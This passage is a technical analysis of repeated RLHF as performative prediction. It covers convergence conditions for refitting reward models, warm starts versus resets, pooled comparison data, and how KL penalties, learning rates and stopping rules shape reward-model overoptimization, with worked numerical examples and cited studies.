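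Networks of a fixed size generally do not form a convex set, so the paper has only a weaker result for them, limited to squared error. The factor doubles, and refitting approaches a neighbourhood of the stable function. The size of that neighbourhood depends on how well the network can approximate the best predictor. The experiments used a small network on credit data, in a simulation where applicants were more likely to have their features redrawn if the model predicted default. Refitting converged at the two settings where the doubled factor was below 1 (0.22 and 0.86). The paper also shows why the χ² divergence is needed. If the Wasserstein distance replaces it, refitting on some problems alternates between two models forever, however small ε is.

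Mofakhami and colleagues do not apply the theorem to reward models, but one can do so by treating the gap between two scores as the prediction. The constant δ(x) then disappears, and so do the duplicate parameters. The loss is strongly convex if no gap exceeds some cap B, in which case γ/M equals 1/(1 + exp(B)). The condition for convergence becomes

√(Cε) < 1/(1 + exp(B)),

which is 0.12 for a cap of 2 points and 0.007 for a cap of 5.

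This condition is hard to satisfy with exact policies. When two reward models are close, the χ² divergence between their exact policies is about 1/κ² times the mean squared difference between their gaps, so Cε is at least 1/κ². Convergence then needs κ above 1 + exp(B), or 8.4 for a cap of 2 points. With κ that large, the policy can make a response at most about a third more likely than the reference policy does, whatever the cap. Comparing reward models by their predictions solves the uniqueness problem, but the convergence guarantee still covers only policies that stay close to the reference.

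Reusing old data helps convergence somewhat. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that the existing convergence bounds are tight when refitting on only the latest data, and that refitting on a combination of earlier datasets converges for a broader class of problems. RLHF developers often already pool comparisons from several rounds.

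### A loop with no stable point

Outside these conditions a stable point may not exist. In the threshold example of Perdomo and colleagues from the previous section, the outcome z jumps when the prediction φ crosses 0.5. Refitting with the loss (z − φ)² gives G(φ) = 0 for φ ≥ 0.5 and G(φ) = 1 for φ < 0.5, so the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever. A stable point would have to be 0 or 1, because G takes no other values, but G(0) = 1 and G(1) = 0.

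The loss is smooth and strongly convex (β and γ are both 2), so the failure comes only from the jump in the map. An optimal point still exists. The performative risk is φ² for φ ≥ 0.5 and (1 − φ)² below that, so its minimum is 0.25, at φ = 0.5. The risk is 1 at both φ = 0 and φ = 1, so refitting alternates between the two worst models available.

Removing the jump restores a stable point, but refitting may still not converge to it. Suppose the outcome falls linearly from 1 at φ = 0.4 to 0 at φ = 0.6. Then φ = 0.5 is stable, and ρ is 5. Starting from 0.51, refitting gives 0.45, then 0.75, and then alternates between 0 and 1.

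Perdomo and colleagues proved that a stable point exists whenever the loss is convex and continuous, ε is finite, and the parameters lie in a closed and bounded set. A linear reward model with capped weights meets these conditions if the policies are exact and κ is above zero, but a full neural network does not, because its loss is not convex in the parameters.

### How hard a stable point is to find

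When refitting fails, no other efficient algorithm is likely to find the stable point in general. Anagnostides and colleagues showed that finding an approximately stable point is PPAD-hard once ρ exceeds 1 by a small margin. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution but no known fast general way to find one, and computing a Nash equilibrium of a game is among the hardest of them. The margin shrinks as the accepted error shrinks. For an error of 0.001, the problem is already hard at ρ of about 1.07.

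In the proof, the loss is ½‖φ‖² − φ·z and the data point is z = g(φ), so a refit returns g(φ). The map g moves φ a small fraction of the way towards T(φ), where T is any function whose fixed points are hard to find. The stable points are then exactly the fixed points of T, and the small step keeps ρ close to 1. Anagnostides and colleagues also proved that an algorithm that learns about the map only by deploying models and refitting may need a number of deployments that grows exponentially with the number of parameters. In RLHF each deployment would be a full round, and Meta's production loop went through only 15 versions.

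These worst-case results depend on being free to choose the map, and an RLHF map has much more structure than an arbitrary one. Anagnostides and colleagues leave open how hard it is to find stable points in ordinary strategic classification, which resembles RLHF, and suspect that it may be easier. Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that randomizing over several models also avoids the hardness.

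### When the true preferences are stable

There is a case in which RLHF has an obvious stable point, whatever the map. Suppose that raters' preferences between two given responses never change, and that some reward model r* in the developers' class matches them exactly. Consider a single comparison in which raters choose the first response with probability p, while a candidate reward model predicts q. The candidate's expected loss is

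−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q).

H(p) is the loss from the raters' own disagreement, which no reward model can avoid. The KL term is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. Since r* has q = p on every comparison, it minimizes the loss on each one, and therefore on any mixture of them. This makes r* a best fit to the data from every policy, including the policy trained against r*, so r* is stable.

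The data must cover all the responses for r* to be the only stable point, up to the constant δ(x). If the policy gives every response some probability, any other best fit must also match p on every pair, so it has the same gaps as r* and differs from it only by δ(x). The refitting rule G returns r* from every starting point, so with unlimited data the developers would reach r* after one refit, even if ρ were in the thousands. The flattery example in the previous section fails the coverage condition because none of its comparisons contains a plain answer.

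r* need not be performatively optimal. Its performative risk is the average of H(p) over the pairs that its own policy writes. H(p) is 0.69 when raters split evenly and 0.37 when they split 88 to 12. A less accurate reward model could have a lower risk if its policy wrote pairs with clearer winners and it predicted those pairs well.

If the raters' preferences are fixed and the data cover all responses, the policy's influence on the data can change the refitted reward model only when the model class does not contain r* or the data are finite. Otherwise, the raters' preferences must change for it to have an effect.

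### Which of these happens in practice

Every real loop has finite data, and a small κ magnifies the resulting errors in the reward model. A round in the experiments of Wolf and colleagues yields 2,000 responses, so a type of response that the policy writes once in 10,000 times has an 18% chance of appearing at all. Suppose it doesn't appear, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 0.001 points above everything else. With κ = 0.0001, the exact policy multiplies its odds by exp(10), about 22,000, and writes it 69% of the time. The next round's comparisons will then include it and correct the score, but mistakes about other rare responses remain.

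Experimental results are consistent with this. Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate halves of their data, and the models' scores diverged at the high end, although only the sample differed. Wolf and colleagues got their best results when they pooled the comparisons from all rounds. In the ideal case, the old comparisons would make no difference because each new round would be enough to identify r*.

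Limited capacity is also common. Wolf and colleagues build it into their simulation, where the gold model is far larger than the reward models that learn from it. Limited capacity can cause a cycle even with unlimited data and fixed raters. Suppose raters like responses of 200 words best and take off one point for every 100 words above or below that, while the reward model can only multiply length by a weight. If the weight is positive, the policy writes responses longer than 200 words. Raters prefer the shorter of these, so the refit gives a weight of −1 point per 100 words. The policy then writes responses shorter than 200 words, raters prefer the longer of these, and the weight returns to +1. A reward model that could also score the distance from 200 words would match the raters on both sides, if the policy wrote some responses on each side.

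Even a very large reward model may be unable to represent r*, because raters may not follow the Bradley-Terry model. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose et al., 2026) tested this on 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. It gave each language model one score and found that the log-odds in votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as large as the scores implied. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. The paper attributes this to people judging near-copies on the few details in which they differ.

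Bakshi and colleagues offer the extension to RLHF only as a hypothesis, because a reward model scores individual answers. If it holds, comparisons within a policy would follow a steeper scale than comparisons between policies, since two samples from one policy are very similar. No single set of scores would fit both kinds of comparison, so the best fit would depend on the mixture of comparisons, and therefore on which policies generated the answers.

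It is less clear how much raters change. Simulations exclude this by keeping the gold model fixed across rounds, but in a production loop the raters change as well as the policy. Raters who have read hundreds of flattering answers may start to mark flattery down, which would make the target r* depend on what the developers deployed. The Meta figures on reward models going out of date could reflect such a shift, among other causes.

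## Warm starts: when the data depend on earlier policies

The convergence results so far require that deploying the same reward model always produce the same data. With a warm start, each round of policy training continues from the previous round's policy, so this requirement fails even if the raters never change.

Some developers continue training the previous round's model, and others do not. *Look Back to Move Forward* (2026) describes five rounds of reinforcement learning for a model that plans image generation. Each round collects data with the previous checkpoint and continues training from it. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) does not train the previous round's policy and reward model any further, to avoid overfitting.

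### One reward model, two policies

The following example is illustrative and doesn't come from any paper. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, and the reward model scores A higher by a gap g. The policy has a single parameter z, the log-odds of A, and writes A with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Gradient ascent on the expected score gives

dz/dt = g·p(1 − p).

Because 1/(p(1 − p)) equals exp(z) + 2 + exp(−z), this integrates to

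F(z_end) = F(z_start) + g·t, where F(z) = exp(z) − exp(−z) + 2z.

So F grows linearly with training time, but p does not. The table shows results for four policies trained against the same reward model for the same time, with g·t = 20.

| Starting z | Share of A at the start | Share of A at the end | g·t needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 94% | 0 |
| −2 | 12% | 85% | 11 |
| −4 | 1.8% | 2.7% | 63 |
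| −6 | 0.25% | 0.26% | 415 |

The gradient contains the factor p(1 − p), so a policy that almost never writes A learns almost nothing from A's high score. Sampling makes this worse. If a training batch contained 256 responses to this prompt, a policy at z = −6 would have a 53% chance of never writing A.

The two extreme policies also give the developers different amounts of useful data. In 1,000 pairs of responses, the policy that started at 50% produces about 119 pairs with one A and one B, while the policy that started at −6 produces about 5. The other pairs compare an answer with itself, so they contain no information about the gap.

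A reward model's stability can also depend on the starting policy. In the previous section's example, raters like responses of 200 words best, and a length weight of +1 becomes −1 after the refit. The sign flips only if policy training can lengthen the responses past 200 words. Suppose an earlier reward model has pushed the policy so far towards short responses that training can no longer move it past 200 words. Raters then prefer the longer of its short responses, so the weight stays at +1 after the refit and the reward model is stable.

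### When history fades and when it accumulates

In the two-answer example, each round adds its own g·t to F. After k rounds of equal length,

F(z_k) = F(z_0) + t(g₁ + … + g_k).

The gap from the first round counts as much as the latest one. If an early reward model wrongly favoured B, undoing the error takes just as much training against a later one with an equal gap in favour of A.

A KL penalty towards a fixed reference policy makes the history fade in principle. If the reference has log-odds z₀, the equation becomes

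dz/dt = p(1 − p)(g − κ(z − z₀)),

and every run moves towards z₀ + g/κ, which is the exact optimum. But for g = 1 and κ = 0.0001, the optimum is 10,000 above z₀, and training slows down exponentially on the way. Even reaching z = 20 from z = 0 takes a g·t of about 490 million. Two runs with different starting points would eventually write the same responses, but no real run lasts that long.

If the reference policy moves as well, even perfect optimization retains the history. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied training in which the reference is periodically replaced by the current policy. The exact policy multiplies the reference by exp(r/κ), so moving the reference i times multiplies the original policy by exp(r/κ) i times. With one reward model, this is the same as a fixed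 reference and a penalty of κ/i. When the reward model changes between rounds, the same argument gives

π_k(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp((r₁(x, y) + … + r_k(x, y))/κ).

The policy is optimal for the sum of all reward models so far, so the latest one does not determine it.

The equivalence with a weaker penalty holds only for exact optimization. On a summarization task, Ackermann and colleagues trained a policy with 1 billion parameters against one reward model. Its summaries beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time with a moving reference policy and 62.2% with a fixed one, and no fixed penalty they tried matched the moving reference policy. The training path can therefore matter even when the optimum is the same, and continuing from an earlier policy is not always harmful. However, a policy with 1.5 billion parameters from another model family gained nothing (82.0% against 82.5%).

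### Four rounds with three starting rules

The most direct evidence on warm starts in repeated RLHF comes from Wolf and colleagues. They took instructions from AlpacaFarm, a 52,000-instruction dataset for simulating human feedback, and trained the supervised checkpoint on 10,000 of its example answers. In each round, they trained a reward model for five epochs from the same initial checkpoint. During policy training, they used the gold reward model to score the policy's answers to 2,000 unseen instructions every 300 steps. They usually ran eight random seeds per setting, but one setting had four.

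They compared three ways of starting each round's policy training.

| Starting rule | Starting weights in round k | Result over four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | The supervised checkpoint | Improved with each round; most robust overall |
| Interpolation | An average of the previous round's starting and final weights | Improved on average, but strongly overoptimized seeds did not recover |
| Last policy | The previous round's final weights | Overoptimized again in round 2; mean gold score no higher than zero in rounds 3 and 4 |

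Interpolation is a partial reset. With an equal average of the two sets of weights, the supervised checkpoint still contributes an eighth of the starting weights in round 4. It contributes nothing when each round starts from the last policy.

The comparison between the last-policy rule and the reset is fairly well controlled, because both could train the reward model on an equal sample from every round so far. Only the reset version kept improving. Wolf and colleagues attribute the last-policy version's failure to falling entropy, meaning that the policy's responses became less varied during training. But they didn't test this separately, and the reward models also differed, because each learned from its own policy's responses. A poor starting policy and poor data from that policy could both have contributed.

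Interpolation did better with the larger, 160-million-parameter reward model. Wolf and colleagues hypothesize that it might match or overtake the reset after more than four rounds.

### Old comparisons and new ones

Wolf and colleagues also varied which comparisons each reward model learned from, while resetting the policy every round. They used only the latest comparisons, concatenated those from all rounds, or sampled equally from all rounds to keep the dataset the same size. By the fourth round, all three options prevented the collapse beyond 200 nats that had followed the first round. Concatenation scored highest, especially between 50 and 200 nats, and was already ahead in the second round.

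Much of that advantage probably comes from the amount of data. By round 4, the concatenated dataset has four times as many comparisons as the others. The sampled and latest-only datasets are the same size, and sampling did only slightly better. Limiting the sample to one comparison per prompt helped only modestly. When the reward models were small, averaging their scores or weights gave no clear gain over using the latest one alone. With larger reward models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score came close to concatenation by round 4.

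The mismatch with the gold model persisted even as average scores improved. Wolf and colleagues rescaled both models' scores to the same mean and variance and measured how much their distributions differed. In every round, the difference grew again at high KL divergence, when the policy had moved beyond the responses in the training data.

These experiments used a small policy and fixed raters, and stopped after four rounds. Wolf and colleagues defend the small policy by citing earlier work in which policy size did not affect the shape of the overoptimization curve. That work covered only single rounds, so it doesn't show whether larger policies recover better from a bad warm start.

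### Policies that stop learning

More recent work on larger models supports the entropy explanation, though mostly outside RLHF. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on either competition mathematics or a tool-use benchmark, then continued training the best checkpoint on the other task. Policies trained with GRPO learned the second task poorly, while those trained with entropy-preserving methods did much better in both orders, on average over three seeds. Within a single task, GRPO reduced entropy by nearly 90%.

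GRPO was also weaker than the entropy-preserving methods on a single task, so the starting policy may not explain the whole gap on the second task. Petrenko and colleagues also found that rounding probabilities to 16 bits distorted the clipping in PPO-style algorithms and made entropy fall faster. Some reported collapses may therefore be numerical artefacts. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) identifies the clipping threshold, reuse of responses from older policies, and the diversity of the training data as other influences on entropy.

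Supervised training can also saturate a policy and slow its later reinforcement learning. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics, using either 2 or 32 epochs of supervised training, and then applied the same reinforcement learning to both versions. The longer supervised training reduced the entropy per token from 0.184 to 0.024. The 32-epoch version started with a slightly higher average score (10.0 against 9.1), but gained only 4.9 points from reinforcement learning, while the 2-epoch version gained 7.9. The 32-epoch version also had larger gradients, but its weights moved less.

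Using a larger model may only delay plasticity loss, the declining ability of a network to learn from new data. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) studied GPT-style models during pretraining and found that larger models kept learning for longer, but the delay grew more slowly than the number of parameters. Whether the same relationship holds for repeated RLHF is unknown.

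### A map with memory

*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2022) extends performative prediction to cases where the data depend on the past. It replaces the distribution map with a transition map Tr(d; φ), which takes the last data distribution d and the new model φ and returns the next distribution. In the lender's case, the state is the applicants' current features, which a new scoring rule changes only gradually.

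A distribution d is a fixed point for a model φ if Tr(d; φ) = d, meaning that deploying φ again leaves the data unchanged. The pair (d, φ) is a stable pair if d is a fixed point for φ and φ has the lowest loss on d. Neither the data nor the model then changes in the next round.

Their convergence theorem needs a smooth and strongly convex loss, as before, and a transition map with joint sensitivity ε:

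W₁(Tr(d; φ), Tr(d′; φ′)) ≤ ε W₁(d, d′) + ε‖φ − φ′‖.

Take two loops whose distributions and models differ by a total of s. After one step, their distributions differ by at most εs. Refitting on those distributions gives models that differ by at most (β/γ)εs. The total after one step is therefore at most ε(1 + β/γ)s, and the loops converge to a single stable pair if

ε(1 + β/γ) < 1.

This is stricter than the condition εβ/γ < 1 for data without memory. Brown and colleagues show why with an example in which the data are a single number d, the loss is (d − φ)², and the next data are 1 + εd + εφ. Each refit sets φ equal to d, so φₜ₊₁ = 1 + 2εφₜ, and each change in φ is 2ε times the last. With ε = 0.6, that factor is 1.2, and this is the diverging rule from the first section. Without memory, the data would be 1 + 0.6φ, and refitting would converge to 2.5.

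The stricter condition can be rearranged as (ε/(1 − ε))·β/γ < 1, where ε/(1 − ε) limits how far apart the fixed points for two models can be, per unit of difference between the models. The stricter condition is therefore the original one applied to the response after the data have settled. With ε = 0.6, ε/(1 − ε) is 1.5, so the long-run response is too strong even though the immediate response to a new model looks mild.

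Brown and colleagues also analyse delayed refitting, in which the bank keeps one rule in place until the data have almost settled, then refits. In their credit simulation with three groups that react at different speeds, delayed refitting converged in fewer refits at two of the three settings, but needed more rounds of deployment in total.

The equivalent in RLHF would be to keep training the policy against one reward model until its responses stop changing. This would require fewer human labels but would optimize the policy harder against the reward model's errors. In the first round of the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, long training made the gold score collapse.

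### Where the repair fits

Resetting the policy while pooling comparisons fits the framework well if each reset policy depends only on the latest reward model. After k rounds of equal size, 1/k of the pooled comparisons are new and the rest are old. The distribution of pooled comparisons serves as the state. Brown and colleagues study a similar case, in which a constant share of the data responds to the new model. In the pool, that share shrinks over time, so the state also needs to include the round number.

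Pooling can make a loop converge when using only the latest data would not. In the one-dimensional example of the first section, with data at a + bφ, each refit on the latest data multiplies the distance to the stable point by b. With pooling, refit number k multiplies it by 1 − (1 − b)/k. For b = −1.5, four refits on the latest data increase the distance about fivefold, while four refits with pooling reduce it to about 2% of its original size. If b is above 1, pooling doesn't make the loop converge, because the distance still grows, only more slowly. Khorsandi and colleagues proved a similar gain for combinations of earlier datasets.

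### Where it does not

The analogy fits warm starts much worse, because a distribution of responses does not determine how training will change the policy. Suppose the parameter z in the two-answer example is a product of two weights, w·v. The settings (1, 0) and (3, 0) both give z = 0, so both policies write A half the time. Gradient ascent on the two weights changes z at the rate (w² + v²)·g·p(1 − p), so z initially changes nine times as fast for the second policy. The same distribution and reward model therefore lead to two different next distributions, so Tr(d; φ) is not a function of d and φ.

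The state would have to include the policy's weights and often the optimizer's running averages of past gradients. *Long-MDR* (2026) describes a training method for research agents that returns to an earlier checkpoint when entropy keeps falling and the reward stops rising, restoring both the weights and the optimizer state.

Taking the weights as the state makes the next policy a function again, apart from random draws, but the convergence theorem also needs ε below 1. Two policies that train against the same reward model would have to end up closer together than they started. In the two-answer example, they move farther apart when a saturated policy recovers. A policy that starts at z = −6 writes A 0.247% of the time and reaches 50% after a g·t of 415. A policy that starts 0.001 percentage points higher reaches 60% at the same g·t, so the difference grows by a factor of about 10,000.

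When ε is below 1, each model also has exactly one fixed point. In RLHF without a KL penalty, a policy that always gives the same answer to a prompt is a fixed point for every reward model, because training has no other answer to reinforce. Raters then compare identical responses, on which every reward model has the same loss of 0.69. Any reward model therefore forms a stable pair with such a policy, however bad its answers are.

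The definition of optimality has the same problem. Brown and colleagues call a model optimal if it has the lowest loss on the data distribution it eventually produces when it stays deployed forever. Without a KL penalty, endless training concentrates the policy on one answer per prompt whenever the reward model scores one answer above all others, so all such reward models have a long-run loss of 0.69. With a fixed reference and κ above zero, the long-run policy is the exact optimum, so the distribution map is the same as under exact optimization, but reaching that policy would take unrealistically long training runs.

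Brown and colleagues point out that even in ordinary applications there is no clear way to verify that a fixed transition map exists or how sensitive it is. They recommend reading their guarantees as conditional. Farina and Perdomo allow the data to depend in any way on the whole history of models, and replace the stable pair with a stable sequence.

### What a reset restores, and its price

Starting each round from the supervised checkpoint, with the same settings, prompts and random draws, restores D(φ). Developers can then test a reward model for stability without knowing which policies came before it. A reset also removes saturation from earlier rounds and keeps old reward models' mistakes from persisting in the weights. The responses those mistakes encouraged remain in the pool, where raters' labels can correct the mistakes.

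The drawback of resetting is that each round must repeat the earlier training. Suppose the reward model always favours A by the same gap, and each round provides a g·t of 20. A reset policy ends every round at 94%, while a warm-started one reaches 98.6% after the fourth. To keep up, the reset policy would have to train twice as long in round 2, three times as long in round 3 and four times as long in round 4, for a total of ten rounds' worth of training instead of four. Wolf and colleagues also note that resetting limits what continued optimization could achieve. In their experiments, every rule used the same 6,000 steps per round, and a full four-round run took about 35 hours on a single GPU.

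A partial reset reduces this drawback but loses some of the model's skill. Liu and colleagues moved their over-trained model's weights halfway back to the base model's and reset a small set of neurons completely. This lowered the average score before reinforcement learning from 10.0 to 5.4, but raised the score afterwards from 14.9 to 17.5. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the gain was only 1.4 points.

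## Optimizer settings and stopping points

Resetting the policy each round restores the distribution map D(φ) only if the developers also keep the same training settings λ, such as the KL coefficient κ, the learning rate, the number of steps, the clipping range and the stopping rule.

### One reward model, many policies

Training against a fixed reward model produces a sequence of policies, and developers would collect different comparisons from each. In the previous section's two-answer example, which uses illustrative numbers, the policy starts out writing answer A 12% of the time, and the reward model favours A by a gap g.

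| Training time g·t | Share of A | Pairs with one A and one B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 21% |
| 5 | 21% | 33% |
| 11 | 48% | 50% |
| 20 | 85% | 26% |
| 40 | 96% | 8% |

The phrase "the policy trained against this reward model" could refer to any row after the first. Stopping at 40 instead of 11 leaves about a sixth as many informative pairs for the next refit.

In this example, the learning rate and the number of steps matter only through their product, which sets t. Real training is less orderly. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with a bonus for varied output in place of the KL penalty. At a learning rate of one millionth, all three overoptimized. At a tenth of that rate, the smallest and largest trained stably, but the middle one still overoptimized. With a KL penalty,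 the middle model was stable even at the higher rate. These were single runs, so the odd result for the middle model may be due to chance.

PPO's clipping range applies to each update separately. The objective uses the ratio of a token's probability under the new policy to its probability under the policy that generated the batch. When a token did better than expected, the objective rewards a higher ratio only up to a limit, which is 1.2 for a clipping range of 0.2 (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The next batch starts from the updated policy, so the increases compound. Ten updates that each raise a token's probability by a fifth multiply it by 6.2. Clipping therefore slows the policy's change but doesn't determine where it ends up. Çağatan and Akgün reduced the clipping range to 0.0001 for their middle model, and the model still drifted and overoptimized.

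If training reached the exact optimum, the penalty coefficient κ alone would determine the final policy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.01 to 0.1 as typical values, which is 100 to 1,000 times what Wolf and colleagues used. It also describes an adaptive controller that varies κ during the run to aim for a target divergence, usually between 4 and 8, so the target replaces κ as the fixed setting. *DAPO* (2025) removes the penalty for training on problems whose answers a rule can check.

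With early stopping, when a run ends depends on what happens during it. In one set of experiments, Ackermann and colleagues stopped training based on the win rate on training prompts. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends a run if the KL divergence grows by more than a set proportion for several steps in a row, or if the training reward keeps falling too fast or stays at zero.

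### The gold score along the path

Overoptimization curves show how much the stopping point matters. In the experiments that introduced them, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label comparisons for reward models with 3 million to 3 billion. They trained policies with PPO and plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The curves fit the form

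R(d) = d(c₁ − c₂ log d),

where R is the gain in gold score and the constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the reward model.

The gain peaks at d = exp(c₁/c₂ − 1) and returns to zero at exp(c₁/c₂), which is 2.7 times as far. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to the steps. By these fits, training for about 2.7 times the best number of steps leaves the policy no better than when it started.

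In their experiments, the penalty κ worked like a stopping rule. The gold score levelled off earlier with a larger penalty, but runs with different penalties had the same gold score at the same divergence. If that held generally, λ would reduce to one number, the distance travelled along a single curve. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) offers some support. It varied the penalty for PPO and a second algorithm, which gave similar reward-model scores at similar divergences.

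However, policies with equal gold scores can write different responses. Gao and colleagues found that runs with a penalty had higher reward-model scores at the same divergence, so the policies must have been writing different responses. They warned that the result could be sensitive to other settings. Ackermann and colleagues found a clearer difference when they trained policies on AlpacaFarm instructions and used another language model as the judge. The 3-billion-parameter policy beat the reference answers 44.2% of the time without a penalty and 52.8% with a tuned one. Both runs used early stopping, so the penalty added a benefit beyond that of stopping early.

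The best stopping point also depends on the policy and the reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies with online DPO, which updates the policy directly on a judge's verdicts about pairs of its own new responses. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes. When the policies were trained against a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasons before its verdict, the gold score peaked around step 130 for the 8-billion-parameter policy and around step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter policy. Two smaller policies were still near their best when training ended, around step 460.

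The stopping point can change which judge looks better. With the trained judge, the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at a gold rating of 803 but had dropped to 501 by step 460. With an untrained judge of the same size, it peaked lower but was at 542 at step 460.

Results on whether a larger κ helps are mixed. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports that raising κ from 0.01 to 0.1 in PPO lowered the reward-model score but raised the win rate. When Raychev and colleagues lowered the corresponding coefficient in online DPO from 0.1 to 0.002, the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122. The coefficients aren't directly comparable, but both results would make sense if quality rises to a peak and then falls as optimization continues. In that case, a stronger penalty helps a run that would overshoot the peak and holds back one that would not have reached it.

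### A family of maps

If the starting policy, the prompts and the random draws are fixed, each choice of settings λ gives an ordinary distribution map D_λ, with its own sensitivity, refitting rule and stable points. D_λ(φ) is the distribution of comparisons that the policy trained on reward model φ produces under those settings.

A reward model can be stable under one choice of λ and not under another, so "the stable reward model" is defined only once λ is specified. In the example where raters prefer 200-word responses, the stopping point can determine stability, just as the starting policy did. Suppose the supervised checkpoint writes about 150 words and the reward model's weight on length is +1. If training stops when responses reach 180 words, the refit returns +1, and the reward model is stable. If training continues until all responses are longer than 200 words, the refit returns −1,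 and the reward model is not stable.

The exception is a reward model r* that matches fixed raters exactly. It is a best fit to any data, so it is stable under every λ.

The settings also affect whether refitting converges. In the one-dimensional example with data at a + bφ, a longer training run might make the data depend more strongly on the model, raising b. With a = 1, raising b from 0.5 to 0.8 moves the stable point from 2 to 5, and raising it to 1.2 makes refitting diverge.

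### Settings that change between rounds

Developers have good reasons to change λ as the loop continues. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the best amount of optimization depends on the amount of preference data. In their model, the possible gain in gold score grows as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. Beyond K of about log M, moving the policy further brings no benefit and risks overoptimization. Reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model, matched the predicted dependence on M closely.

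If a developer pools four rounds of equal size, M is four times as large as after the first round, and the best K rises by log 4, or about 1.4 nats. These figures don't transfer directly to PPO, because Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted sampled responses instead of training policies, and Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses far more KL than selection does. But more data still justifies more optimization, so keeping λ fixed to keep the map fixed may waste information from the later rounds.

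This example, which is not from any paper, shows what changing settings can do. Suppose the refitting rule is φₜ₊₁ = aₜ + 0.5φₜ and the developers alternate between a = 0, which has its stable point at 0, and a = 1, which has its stable point at 2. Under either setting alone, each refit halves the distance to the stable point.

Starting from 0 with a = 1, the alternating loop gives 1, 0.5, 1.25, 0.625, 1.3125 and 0.656. It approaches a cycle between 4/3 and 2/3, since 1 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 4/3 and 0.5 × 4/3 = 2/3, and reaches neither stable point. A developer who tested for stability by checking whether φ changed would see it move by about 2/3 every round and might conclude that the map was too steep, although ρ is only 0.5.

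The loop also performs poorly while it cycles, because each refit adapts the model to data from the setting about to be replaced. The expected loss (z − φ)² is 4/9 in every round, compared with 1/4 for a model held at φ = 1. Pooling the data from all rounds would also bring the loop to φ = 1, although 1 is not a stable point of either setting.

The model gets closer to a stable point when the developers change settings less often. If they keep each setting for four rounds, it comes within 0.12 of the current stable point before the next switch. If they stop changing settings, it converges.

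### Partially performative prediction

A recent extension of performative prediction allows stable points to move. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, assume that only part of the data responds to the model, while the rest changes for outside reasons. In round t the distribution is

D_t(φ) = (1 − αₜ)D(φ) + αₜPₜ,

where Pₜ is the outside distribution and αₜ its share of the data. Each round has its own stable point φₜˢ, the model that would be stable if round t's distribution map lasted forever.

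Because the stable point keeps moving, Lee and Zrnic measure stability regret instead of whether refitting converges. Stability regret is the sum, over all rounds, of how much the deployed model's performative risk exceeds that of the current stable point. If it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average gap shrinks to zero.

The outside data make refitting steadier. After one refit, the model's distance to the current stable point is at most (1 − αₜ)ρ times what it was, where ρ = εβ/γ as before, so the condition on the sensitivity relaxes to

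ε < γ/((1 − α)β),

where α is the smallest outside share in any round. In the one-dimensional example with a = 1 and b = 1.2, refitting diverges. If a quarter of the data sat at 0 whatever the model, the rule would become φₜ₊₁ = 0.75 + 0.9φₜ, which converges to 7.5.

Under this condition, the regret after T rounds is at most

L/(1 − (1 − α)ρ) · (‖φ₁ − φ₁ˢ‖ + Δ₁ + … + Δ_{T−1}),

where L is the most the performative risk can change per unit of φ, and Δₜ is how far the stable point moves between rounds t and t + 1. The sum of the Δₜ is the path length. Lee and Zrnic show that the path is short when the outside distribution changes slowly and its share stays steady. If nothing outside changes, the path length is zero, and the total regret stays bounded however many rounds there are.

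The test used credit data from 30,000 people, with simulated applicants who adjust their features. When the outside group changed at random each round, regret was lowest if that group's share of the data shrank quickly. When the outside group stayed fixed, regret was lowest if it made up all the data.

In RLHF, the mixture describes comparisons that don't come from the current policy. The open-source comparisons kept in Llama 2's training data are a fixed P whose share falls as new comparisons arrive. Users may also bring new topics or change their tastes for reasons unrelated to the model. The mixture fits these changes less well because the policy still writes the responses to the new prompts, so those comparisons also depend on φ.

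Changes to training settings don't fit the mixture. If the developers double the number of training steps, every new comparison comes from a different policy, and no fixed share of the data is independent of φ. In the alternating example, all the data are at 0.5φ in one round and at 1 + 0.5φ in the next. Adding an outside group to the first distribution would put data at two points instead of moving all of it.

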